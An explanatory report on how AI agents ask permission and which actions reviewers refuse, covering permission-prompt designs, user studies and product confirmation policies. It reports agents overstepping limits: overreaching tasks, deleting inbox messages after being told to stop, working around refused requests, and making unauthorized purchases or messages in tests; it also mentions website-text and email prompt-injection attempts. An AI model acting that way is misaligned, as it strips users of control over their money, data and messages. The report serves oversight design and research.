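# Which agent actions human reviewers withhold, and why

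## How an agent's action comes before a person

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in other software to complete a task. It can send an email, buy a ticket, delete a file or run a command. Many agents pause before some of these actions and ask a person, the reviewer, to allow or refuse them. The reviewer is usually the user who gave the agent its task. Reviewers typically allow some actions, refuse others, and keep some to do themselves. Knowing which actions they withhold, and why, can help designers decide how much an agent should do by default without asking.

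Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a decision for developers, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has much more.

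Suppose a user tells an agent to arrange a work trip. The agent proposes to read the user's calendar, book a ride to the airport, email the host, add travel insurance and delete some old files. Reading the calendar, booking the ride and emailing the host serve the task. Adding insurance and deleting files are overreach, meaning that they go beyond what the task called for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, put similar actions into a simulated day for an experiment, including adding a $12 insurance policy and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Yan points out that an action may look useful even though the task never authorized it.

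### From tool call to permission prompt

Agents act through tools, which are operations that other software offers them. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values for that use. To book the ride, the agent might call a tool named "book_ride" and supply an address, a time and a price. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services, which lets the model find and call tools without being told which ones to use. The model only proposes the call. The application around it sends the call to the service, so it can withhold the call before anything happens. Yan built a program that receives each call at this point and forwards it, blocks it or refers it to the user.

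The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the call's inputs before it runs. It does not require either, and it leaves the form of the interaction to each product. Whether a user sees an email before the agent sends it therefore depends on who built the agent.

A permission prompt is the request an application shows when it stops to ask for approval. In one example from Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code asks to run a program's tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a notice that the command requires approval. It then offers four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode in which a model reviews the actions instead; and no.

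Other prompts show more, or much less. *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, advises designers to tell the user whether a change can be reversed and to keep the "allow" button unselected for risky operations. For some permanent deletions, it adds a box where the user must type a confirmation phrase. Some products show only a request to allow the action, with no context. In the trip example, the user might see a bare question about the old files, a file path, or a warning that the files will be permanently deleted.

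A tool's developer writes its name and description, and Yan notes that no central authority checks whether they cover everything the tool does. A prompt that repeats the description may therefore omit some of the tool's functions.

### The answers a reviewer can give

A reviewer withholds an action by refusing it, or by reserving the decision for themselves instead of letting the agent act without asking. Partial approval means letting the agent take some of its proposed actions while refusing, editing or reserving others. Some answers amount to partial approval on their own, and others only when combined with the reviewer's other answers.

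| Answer | In the trip example | Partial approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | The agent books this ride and will ask before the next | Only if the reviewer withholds another action |
| Allow for the session, or always | The agent books this ride and later ones without asking | Only if the reviewer withholds another action |
| Refuse | The old files stay where they are | Yes, if other actions go ahead |
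| Edit | The reviewer corrects the email, then the agent sends it | Yes |
| Skip one item in a batch | The reviewer drops the insurance and allows the other four | Yes |
| Approve a plan | The reviewer accepts all five steps before any of them runs | No, unless the reviewer strikes out or changes a step |
| Take over | The reviewer writes to the host and leaves the rest to the agent | Yes |

Editing is less common than a plain yes or no, but some developers' tools support it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a reviewer approve a tool call, change its arguments, reject it with feedback, or respond directly if the agent has asked a question. Its example of an edit is changing an email's recipient before the email is sent. When several calls are waiting together, each needs a separate decision, according to LangChain's *human in the loop* documentation. Amazon's guidance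 for batches is to show one tool at a time with a "skip" button, so that a reviewer can, for example, decline travel insurance without cancelling the whole trip.

"Always allow" can cover far more than the action on the screen. In Claude Code's example, it covers any command that begins with the same words. In Google's Android Studio programming software, granting the agent one high-level permission, such as writing files, also authorizes all the related sub-tools, according to the help page *Manage agent permissions*. A user who grants such a permission approves actions that no prompt has yet described.

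When an agent drafts a plan, the user can make decisions earlier. Feng and colleagues describe some designs that let the user add or delete steps in the draft, and others that only let the user request changes and wait for a new plan. They sort such arrangements into five roles for the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off. An observer can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. On the trip, an approver might see only the ride and the insurance, while an observer would learn of the deleted files from the log.

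### Three designs for deciding

Yan distinguishes three ways current systems handle permissions. The simplest is to prompt the reviewer for every action. The trip then produces five prompts, including one for the harmless look at the calendar, and the reviewer sees the details of each action when deciding.

Under automated review, a model checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It might allow the calendar and ride actions and pass the insurance and file actions to the user. The user gets fewer prompts, but the model decides the other cases without showing them to the user.

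Before the agent starts, the user sets a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and the software applies it to every call. In Yan's experiment, the rules covered four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. With "ask" for spending and sending and "never" for deletion, the trip would still bring up prompts for the ride, the insurance and the email, while the files would be protected without a prompt. An "ask" rule therefore postpones the decision until the action comes up, whereas "allow" and "never" settle it in advance.

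Such rules also depend on software that can tell which calls they cover. Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by type of action from their names, descriptions and input formats, then simulated a "never" rule for each type. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and blocked 4% that they should have allowed. Sending the model's low-confidence answers to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the error rate for ordinary tools may well be lower. Even so, a user who writes "never delete" cannot be certain that the agent will delete nothing.

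Products mix these designs. In Claude Code, the user picks a mode, which sets how often the agent asks for approval, and can add rules. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, a "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode, even the one that skips most prompts.

### What deployed agents do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) has the broadest count of these mechanisms. It covers 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Sixteen of the 21 systems let people restrict which folders, websites or other resources the agent can reach. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent runs, and fourteen accept written policies. Most of the mature systems combine several of these mechanisms.

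Two other ideas had no production use. One is to have people label data or tools as trusted or untrusted, and the other is to check each action automatically against the user's original request. Thirteen of the academic papers propose one or the other, while only five study approval at runtime, the mechanism most users encounter.

Most approval prompts in these systems concern a single command or tool call, and the most common set of answers is yes or no with an option to remember the choice. Remembered choices tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found only two systems, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, that supported narrowing an agent's permissions once they had grown. They also found that the richest displays, such as a full plan or a before-and-after view of a file, rarely accompany single-command prompts.

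The review draws on public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material, so it can count the controls a product offers but not how often anyone uses them. Its strongest claim is that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. That may be true of each product as a whole, since a product can offer human controls somewhere in its settings, but it is not true of every action.

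In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it created a draft without asking. A record in the browser marked the call as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had an explicit setting for automated review. It was off by default, and users could not turn it on for only some tools.

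Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they can barely see or control. Their sample of five agents from two companies is small, and these products change quickly, but their tests are better evidence of what actually runs than documentation is. In the trip example, a user who had asked to approve everything might find that the agent had already drafted an email to the host, though this is much less serious than sending one.

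They also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from academic papers. Twelve reduce the work of writing rules, eleven give the rules a formal basis, and twelve enforce them by predictable means, but none fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents allow this.

### How researchers measure withholding

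Studies of withheld actions measure different things, and a high figure on one measure can go with a low figure on another.

Surveys record what people say they would not let an agent do. They can cover any action, including ones no product yet offers, and can reach people who have never used an agent. But refusing in a survey has no practical consequence, such as a trip left unbooked. A stated preference also differs from a judgment that the action is wrong. In Yan's example, the task requires an airport ride, but the user may still want the agent to ask first.

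A standing rule shows more commitment because it will apply to actions the user has not seen yet. It cannot show what the user would decide after seeing the price or the recipient, and a rule of "ask" does not show whether they would say no.

Refusals at a prompt come closest to an actual decision about a particular action. Researchers often report the approval rate, which is the share of prompts that reviewers allow. This rate covers only the actions that reached a prompt. A rule may already have blocked some actions, such as a deletion, and automated review may have approved others, such as a calendar change, so one product's approval rate is a poor guide to another's. A click on "no" also doesn't show the user's reason. Someone who declines to buy insurance may find it too expensive or may already have some. Records should also separate refusals from requests that expired unanswered.

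A person can interrupt an agent while it is working by pausing it, taking over or shutting it off. Interruptions can reveal objections to actions that never produced a prompt, but they can also come too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. People also step in when an agent keeps repeating itself without making progress, so an interruption is not always an objection to a specific action. An agent may be interrupted rarely because the work is going well or because nobody is watching.

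The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions that a reviewer, human or automated, stops. Only this measure compares refusals with an outside standard, so somebody must first decide which actions were harmful or unauthorized. A reviewer can easily inflate the catch rate by refusing everything. Refusing all five actions on the trip would stop both pieces of overreach but leave the user with no trip, so Yan reports the share of required actions completed alongside the share of overreach blocked.

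Approval rates don't measure how well reviewers catch overreach. One reviewer allows the calendar, the ride and the email. Another allows the ride, the insurance and the deletion. Both approve three of the five actions, or 60%, but the first withholds the two that overreach, the insurance and the deletion, while the second allows both.

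## What people refuse when kinds of action are compared

To learn whether people are more likely to refuse some kinds of action than others, researchers have to present the same reviewers with several kinds. A handful of studies from 2025 and 2026 do this. Most ask people what they would refuse, but Yan had people allow or refuse particular actions as an agent proposed them.

### Seven actions nobody requested

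Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026 and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The analysis covers 113 people. Each supervised the same simulated agent through one day as it sorted the inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The day's goals required 11 of the agent's 18 actions, such as replying to a dinner host and booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach. Participants saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient, but were not told whether the task required it.

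Thirty-four people answered a permission prompt for every action. For another 44, a model reviewed the actions first. Yan had run the model beforehand, so everyone in this group got the same decisions. The model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. It blocked nothing, so every refusal came from a person. The remaining 35 people wrote four standing rules before the day began and saw prompts only for actions their rules marked "ask".

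The table gives approvals out of the prompts that each group saw.

| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
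| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

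Participants distinguished overreach from the work they had asked for. Those who saw a prompt for every action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and only 6% of the required ones.

Of the seven overreach actions, people refused the public post most often. Nearly everyone allowed the airport call, perhaps because confirming a flight seems a natural part of preparing for one. The other five actions differ widely, but people refused them at similar rates. Among the 78 people without standing rules, refusals ranged from 56% for the insurance to 64% for the timesheet and the lounge pass, with reading private messages at 60%. In a sample this small, such differences could easily be chance. Each kind of action also appeared only once or twice, so a different price or a more valuable file might have changed the order.

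### What standing rules settled in advance

People who wrote standing rules blocked 40% of overreaching actions (97 of 245), compared with 54% under automated review and 60% with a prompt for every action. After adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20 percentage points less than the group with a prompt for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (3 to 26). Only the difference from the group with a prompt for every action remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Required actions went ahead at a high rate in all three groups.

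Most of the rules participants wrote left the decision to a prompt. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 35 participants, 31 chose "ask" for spending money, 31 for sending or publishing, 29 for deletion and 23 for private data. Ten of the 16 "never" rules and two of the ten "allow" rules were for private data. Judging by the counts of actions that ran or stopped without a prompt, five people let the agent delete things automatically and only one forbade it.

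Across the 35 participants, "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions and "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to a prompt, where participants refused 66 and approved 133. Participants had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. All but two participants approved at least one.

Selection partly explains why people with standing rules approved so much at the prompt. Those determined to protect private data could write "never", which left more willing people to answer the private-data prompts. Selection cannot explain the purchase approvals, since 31 of the 35 people saw those prompts. Even if the other four would all have refused the insurance, 54% of the group would have approved it, against 35% of those who saw a prompt for every action. The number of prompts does not explain the difference either, because people with standing rules saw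 10.9 on average, about as many as the ten prompts under automated review. People who had already set a rule may have felt protected and looked less carefully at each request, but the experiment did not test this.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable given what participants knew. The spending, sending and deletion categories each mixed required actions with overreach, and the "never" rules that participants did write blocked 11 required actions. For private data, "never" would have stopped both intrusions without blocking anything useful, but participants could not know that when they set the rule. People may also want to confirm an action that they have directly told an agent to take. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students told an agent to write and send an email. All of them named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate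 or good.

Yan's participants risked no money, files or messages of their own, so they may have approved actions carelessly, or refused them readily because they lost nothing by blocking a useful one. The four categories were coarse, and people might have chosen "ask" less often if the rules had been finer. Assignment also stopped being random near the end of recruitment, when Yan added people only to the standing-rules group. The result was similar among the 94 participants recruited before then, with the standing-rules group blocking 25 points less overreach than people who saw every prompt.

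### What software practitioners say they would refuse

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews and a survey on what limits people set when they use coding agents at work. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then based the survey on the recurring answers. Of the survey's 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions on permissions.

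| Request or circumstance | Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| The access has clear bounds | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| The request does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
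| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root or "sudo" access (full control of the computer) | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Of the respondents, 98.1% are more comfortable with read-only access, yet 61.7% would never let an agent read sensitive data, such as a file of passwords. They seem to use "read-only" for actions that leave their files unchanged, and to consider the secrecy of the contents separately. A permission system that allows all reading by default would fit the preference for read-only access but would let agents read the sensitive data that most respondents want to withhold.

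Many people are cautious about letting an agent delete things, but fewer than a quarter rule it out entirely. Two interviewees withhold actions from the agent even though they don't object to the result. One asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. The other would be "very, very extremely careful" about drivers or system settings and would probably make those changes by hand.

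Most of the interviewees' absolute limits concerned credentials and personal files. One rules out personal information entirely and decides whether a project is safe to share before giving the agent any work on it. Others give blanket approval for a session but keep certain tools, commands, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. Some refuse any use of Git, which records versions of code, although common tools permit some uses of it.

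A limit protects people only if they notice the requests that cross it. About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Most respondents (77%) pay closer attention to write, delete and privilege requests.

Refusing an action may also fail to stop what the reviewer objects to. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools separate a refusal of one action from a refusal of a whole approach. Tools would then treat "you may not read my password file" differently from "do not attempt anything that needs my password".

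The survey's percentages need careful interpretation. Respondents chose from options that the researchers had drawn from the interviews, and leaving "never" unticked does not mean consent. The sample came from professional contacts, social media and online forums, so it probably over-represents people with strong views about permissions. Nobody observed what respondents did when a prompt appeared.

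Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, come closer to measuring actual habits, although they too rely on self-reports. In August and September 2026 they asked 203 developers how often they approve each of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%. This order fits the limits in Salerno and colleagues' survey, but a 15-point gap is modest for actions with such different consequences. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

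Worry did not reliably make developers more careful. About 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference persisted after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who examined line-by-line changes to code were more careful with four kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands.

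Quickly approving a familiar command can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues do not count it as a mistake. They did not ask which actions people had approved in advance, so some developers may see prompts only for riskier actions.

### Comparisons beyond single actions

Studies of whole tasks also find that people are more reluctant to delegate in some areas than in others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. For one task from each of nine areas of life, respondents said how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8% answered "none", compared with 18.7% for personal finance, 10.4% for travel and 9.7% for learning.

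Personal finance divided people. It had the second-highest share of "none" answers and the third-highest share of people who would hand over the entire task, at 17.0%. A single default for financial tasks would therefore suit neither group. The average for finance can hide this split because it is in the middle of the nine areas.

People worried most about privacy in mental health and finance, but these worries did not predict how much they would delegate once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust in the AI and other factors. Trust was the strongest predictor. Many people also wanted to split a task, for example by having the agent find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming one. Someone who would delegate "a lot" of a task may still refuse its last step, so these figures do not directly measure how often people would refuse when an agent asks for approval.

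People can also disagree about whether a minor action needs confirmation. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) reports a questionnaire, with 44 completed responses, in which participants selected which of a medication assistant's actions should be fully automated and which should require confirmation. They selected reminders most often for full automation (25 selections) and incorrect-dose warnings most often for confirmation (20). Routine medication logging received 18 selections for each.

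How much independence developers give agents appears to depend more on the developer than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues also asked their respondents how much independence they gave agents in 11 development activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The rest could partly reflect how individual developers treat particular activities. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the independence 448 Microsoft developers would accept varied by person as well as by task. Developers were less willing to let AI act for them where they felt accountable for the result.

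### Private data and credentials

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) takes the closest look at private data. Its 203 US participants trained an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data with tools. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. The table shows their answers for data that the tools needed.

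| Tool and purpose | Always share | Share this time | Refuse this time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, for work | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Email, for work | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Text messages, for social purposes | 29.2% | 51.4% | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| Cloud drive, for work | 22.6% | 64.5% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Cloud drive, for travel | 17.8% | 56.3% | 9.6% | 16.4% |
| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
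| Tax management | 22.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% | 18.0% |

The two cloud-drive rows show that a tool's name does not reliably predict what people will withhold. The share of "never" answers was almost three times as high in the travel questions, where the drive held passport scans and visa records, as it was for work files.

Refusals were much more common for particular items. Participants withheld a child's name in 65.1% of requests, work information in 57.4%, passport information in 54.0% and a Social Security number in about 46%. Tasks often need such items, so the agent can be unable to finish without them. The study suggests that an agent could sometimes use a dummy value, for instance in place of a child's name.

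People disagreed most about sharing account credentials, where their answers had a standard deviation of 0.498. If sharing counts as 1 and withholding as 0, the maximum possible standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.498 means a split of roughly 55 to 45. The standard deviation for music listening history was 0.125, which means about 98% of people gave the same answer.

Whether people thought the task needed the data had a large effect on what they shared. A quarter of the questions asked for unnecessary data. Participants refused to share it 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it was unnecessary, but shared it 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary. An agent that asks for too much can get it from people who would object if they understood the task better. The researchers had asked about privacy at the start and attached a warning to every permission question, so people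 without such reminders might share even more.

In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to their mother about work, and then compare it with an agent's version that revealed confidential details. Participants received no reminder about privacy until they had chosen. Nearly half (48.0%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Participants then rated how harmful each revealed detail was. By these ratings, harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in the messages they had written to 38.4% in those they chose, or 55.0% if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's version.

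Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected messages that leaked confidential details. Reviewers could see those details but judged the messages on their tone and wording. Today's agents may leak less often, but a newer model does not change what reviewers notice.

### Stated refusals and refusals at the prompt

People's answers about private data appear to contradict each other. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58.9% said they would never grant access to email or other personal information. In Yan's experiment, only ten of 35 people (29%) wrote a "never" rule for private data, and most of those who chose "ask" then approved the agent's requests. Across the group, 36 of the 70 attempts to read bank transactions or private messages went ahead. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, "never share" made up 10.7% of answers about data that the tools needed.

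Saying "never" is a broader refusal than declining one prompt, because it covers every future case. In Yan's experiment, people who saw a prompt for every action refused to let the agent read private messages 65% of the time, slightly more than the share of practitioners who said "never". The difference is much larger for deletion. 23% of practitioners would never allow it, but 65% of the people who saw every prompt refused to let the agent delete the timesheet. Comparing the two studies therefore gives no evidence that people refuse less than they say they will.

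The samples also differ. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, who may handle company secrets and other people's data and whose employers may forbid sharing either. Yan excluded people in the software industry. The wording may matter too, because reading "sensitive data" in a survey may make people think of the worst case, such as a password, whereas Yan's agent asked for recent bank transactions during a day of travel planning.

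The spread probably depends more on whether the task needs the data than on who answered. The 10.7% figure covers data that a tool needed to do what the user had asked. For data that the same participants correctly judged unnecessary, "never share" rose to 41.4% and total refusals reached 62.5%, close to the practitioners' figures. Survey respondents who reject "access to personal information" may be imagining an agent that has no good reason to access it.

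Yan provides better evidence of a gap between what people say and what they approve, because it followed the same people. Before the simulated day, participants said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the standing-rules group, 56 overreach actions later reached a prompt even though the participant had answered "never" to a matching example. Participants approved 24 (43%), and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

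Much of the change happened before any prompt appeared. In 22 cases, a participant answered "never" to both examples in a category or "do it automatically" to both, but the participant set the matching rule for the category in only 11 of them. People with a firm view of the examples often hesitated to apply it to cases they had not seen.

The wording changed as well. One of the earlier questions described an assistant that "decides to read your private messages, which you didn't ask it to touch". The prompt described the action only as "Read your private messages", so participants had to notice the overreach themselves. Some of the 24 approvals may come from this difference rather than a change of mind, but Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

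An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) supports that reading. Each of 80 volunteers reviewed 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents or purchasing. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user in the scenario had set. In one, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine.

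With a conventional prompt, reviewers approved 55.0% of the requests that broke a restriction. Showing the exact details of the tool call lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's own restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. Also linking those steps to their combined consequence lowered it to 24.2%, although this last drop could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from telling reviewers things the conventional prompt left out. But with the fullest display, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and reviewers approved 85.8% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. Each version had only 20 reviewers, and Hossain and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. Even when the screen showed the restriction and its consequence, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the requests that violated the restriction.

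## Sending messages and spending money

Once an agent sends an email, the recipient can read it, forward it or act on it before the user notices a mistake. Once an agent makes a payment, the merchant can likewise charge the card and ship the goods. Both actions also commit the user. A host who gets a message accepting a dinner invitation will expect the user to come, even if the agent wrote the message, and a shop will treat the agent's order as the customer's own.

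Many people decide for themselves whether an agent may send a message or spend money. In Yan's experiment, most of those who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for both. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025. According to the *Operator System Card*, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Its example was an agent buying the wrong shoes, which would inconvenience and frustrate the user. OpenAI therefore required safeguards, such as explicit confirmation, for completing a purchase or sending an email.

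### Confirmation rules in current products

OpenAI later folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it has also withdrawn. The *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent with its own browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this agent should ask the user before any action that could be hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Confirming a booking counts, even if the user pays nothing at the time. Users decide separately which websites the agent may open, but the agent should still ask before making a payment on an allowed website.

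In the ChatGPT desktop app, the agent asks before making a purchase, sending a message on the user's behalf or sharing personal information. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds that instructions from a website cannot authorize any of these. The words "the customer has already agreed to this order" on a shopping page should therefore not authorize a purchase.

Users have more freedom to loosen the rules for apps they connect to ChatGPT, such as an email account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. OpenAI gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that may need extra review, so ChatGPT may still ask before taking them under the low-risk setting. "Allow all" removes the prompts for supported actions. It is not in the standard account-wide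 menu but may be available for a single app.

Google's auto browse, an agent for the Chrome browser, may ask the user to take over to finalize a financial transaction, while it aims to ask for confirmation before sending communications, submitting web forms or scheduling events. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes these rules and warns users that they are responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. The Decoder reported a slightly different rule, in which the agent asks for confirmation before completing a purchase or posting on social media.

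Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* goes further on payments, prohibiting purchases and financial transactions in every mode. It doesn't list sending messages among the actions that are prohibited or always need explicit permission. In the side panel's default mode on many plans, an automated check reviews each action, so a message can go out without the user being asked. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or switch to approving actions themselves, when the work involves money or messages sent in their name.

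| Product | Sending a message | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT desktop app, on websites | Asks first | Asks first |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Depends on the user's setting | Depends on the user's setting |
| Chrome auto browse | Aims to ask first | May hand the step to the user |
| Claude in Chrome | Depends on the mode | Prohibited |

Some developers require approval for a wider range of actions, or leave more of the limits to the user. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the company's agent, Work, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* advises users of Grok Bot to write limits into the request itself. Its example tells the agent to draft a budget change but not to message the advertising agency.

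Google and Anthropic are both stricter about payments than about messages. This may be partly because an email assistant that can never send anything is much less useful, whereas a shopping assistant can do most of its work before the payment. Messages are not necessarily safer, since a user can often return a $40 purchase but can't take back a confidential figure sent to a client.

### How reliably agents ask

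OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, which sets out when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 1.00 for confirming financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for confirmations in general. OpenAI does not define these scores. They may be the share of test cases in which the model asked for approval when it should have, but it is unclear whether asking too often would lower them.

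OpenAI later ran harder tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), placing models in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often each model made an unauthorized transaction or sent an unauthorized external message, with and without the confirmation policy, which users get by default.

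| Model | Transactions, no policy | Transactions, with policy | Messages, no policy | Messages, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For the three GPT-5.6 models, the policy cut unauthorized transactions by 80% or more, but unauthorized messages by only 35% to 53%. A payment usually has a recognizable last step, while an agent can contact someone through an email, a comment, an invitation or a shared document. The policy also requires approval for only some communications, so the model has to determine which ones need it. Astra made far fewer mistakes without the policy and improved less with it.

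These figures do not measure how often an agent asks when it should. A model can avoid an unauthorized purchase by asking, by finding another way to do the task or by giving up. OpenAI does not report how often each happened, or how often the models asked unnecessarily. It designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so mistakes are probably less common in ordinary use.

It is harder for an agent to ask for confirmation when its user is away. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack. The company wrote a separate confirmation policy for them. In early tests, people posing as attackers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI revised the policy, which reduced the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the agent had been told never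 to ask permission. A dot may therefore still ask for confirmation in some cases after being told never to.

Attackers can also use incoming messages to trigger outgoing ones. OpenAI ran 100 simulations in which a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them written to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment. None of the attacks succeeded. In the records OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user.

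### Drafting a message and sending it

An agent can draft a message and leave it in the user's account, where the user can correct, delete or send it. Google lists drafting communications among the ordinary tasks for its Chrome agent and requires confirmation only for sending them. A rule as broad as Mistral's may also cover saving a draft in an outside email account.

Hospitals provide field evidence on what people do with AI-written drafts. Some have added language models to the systems patients use to message their clinicians. The model drafts a reply, and the clinician can start from the draft or from a blank page.

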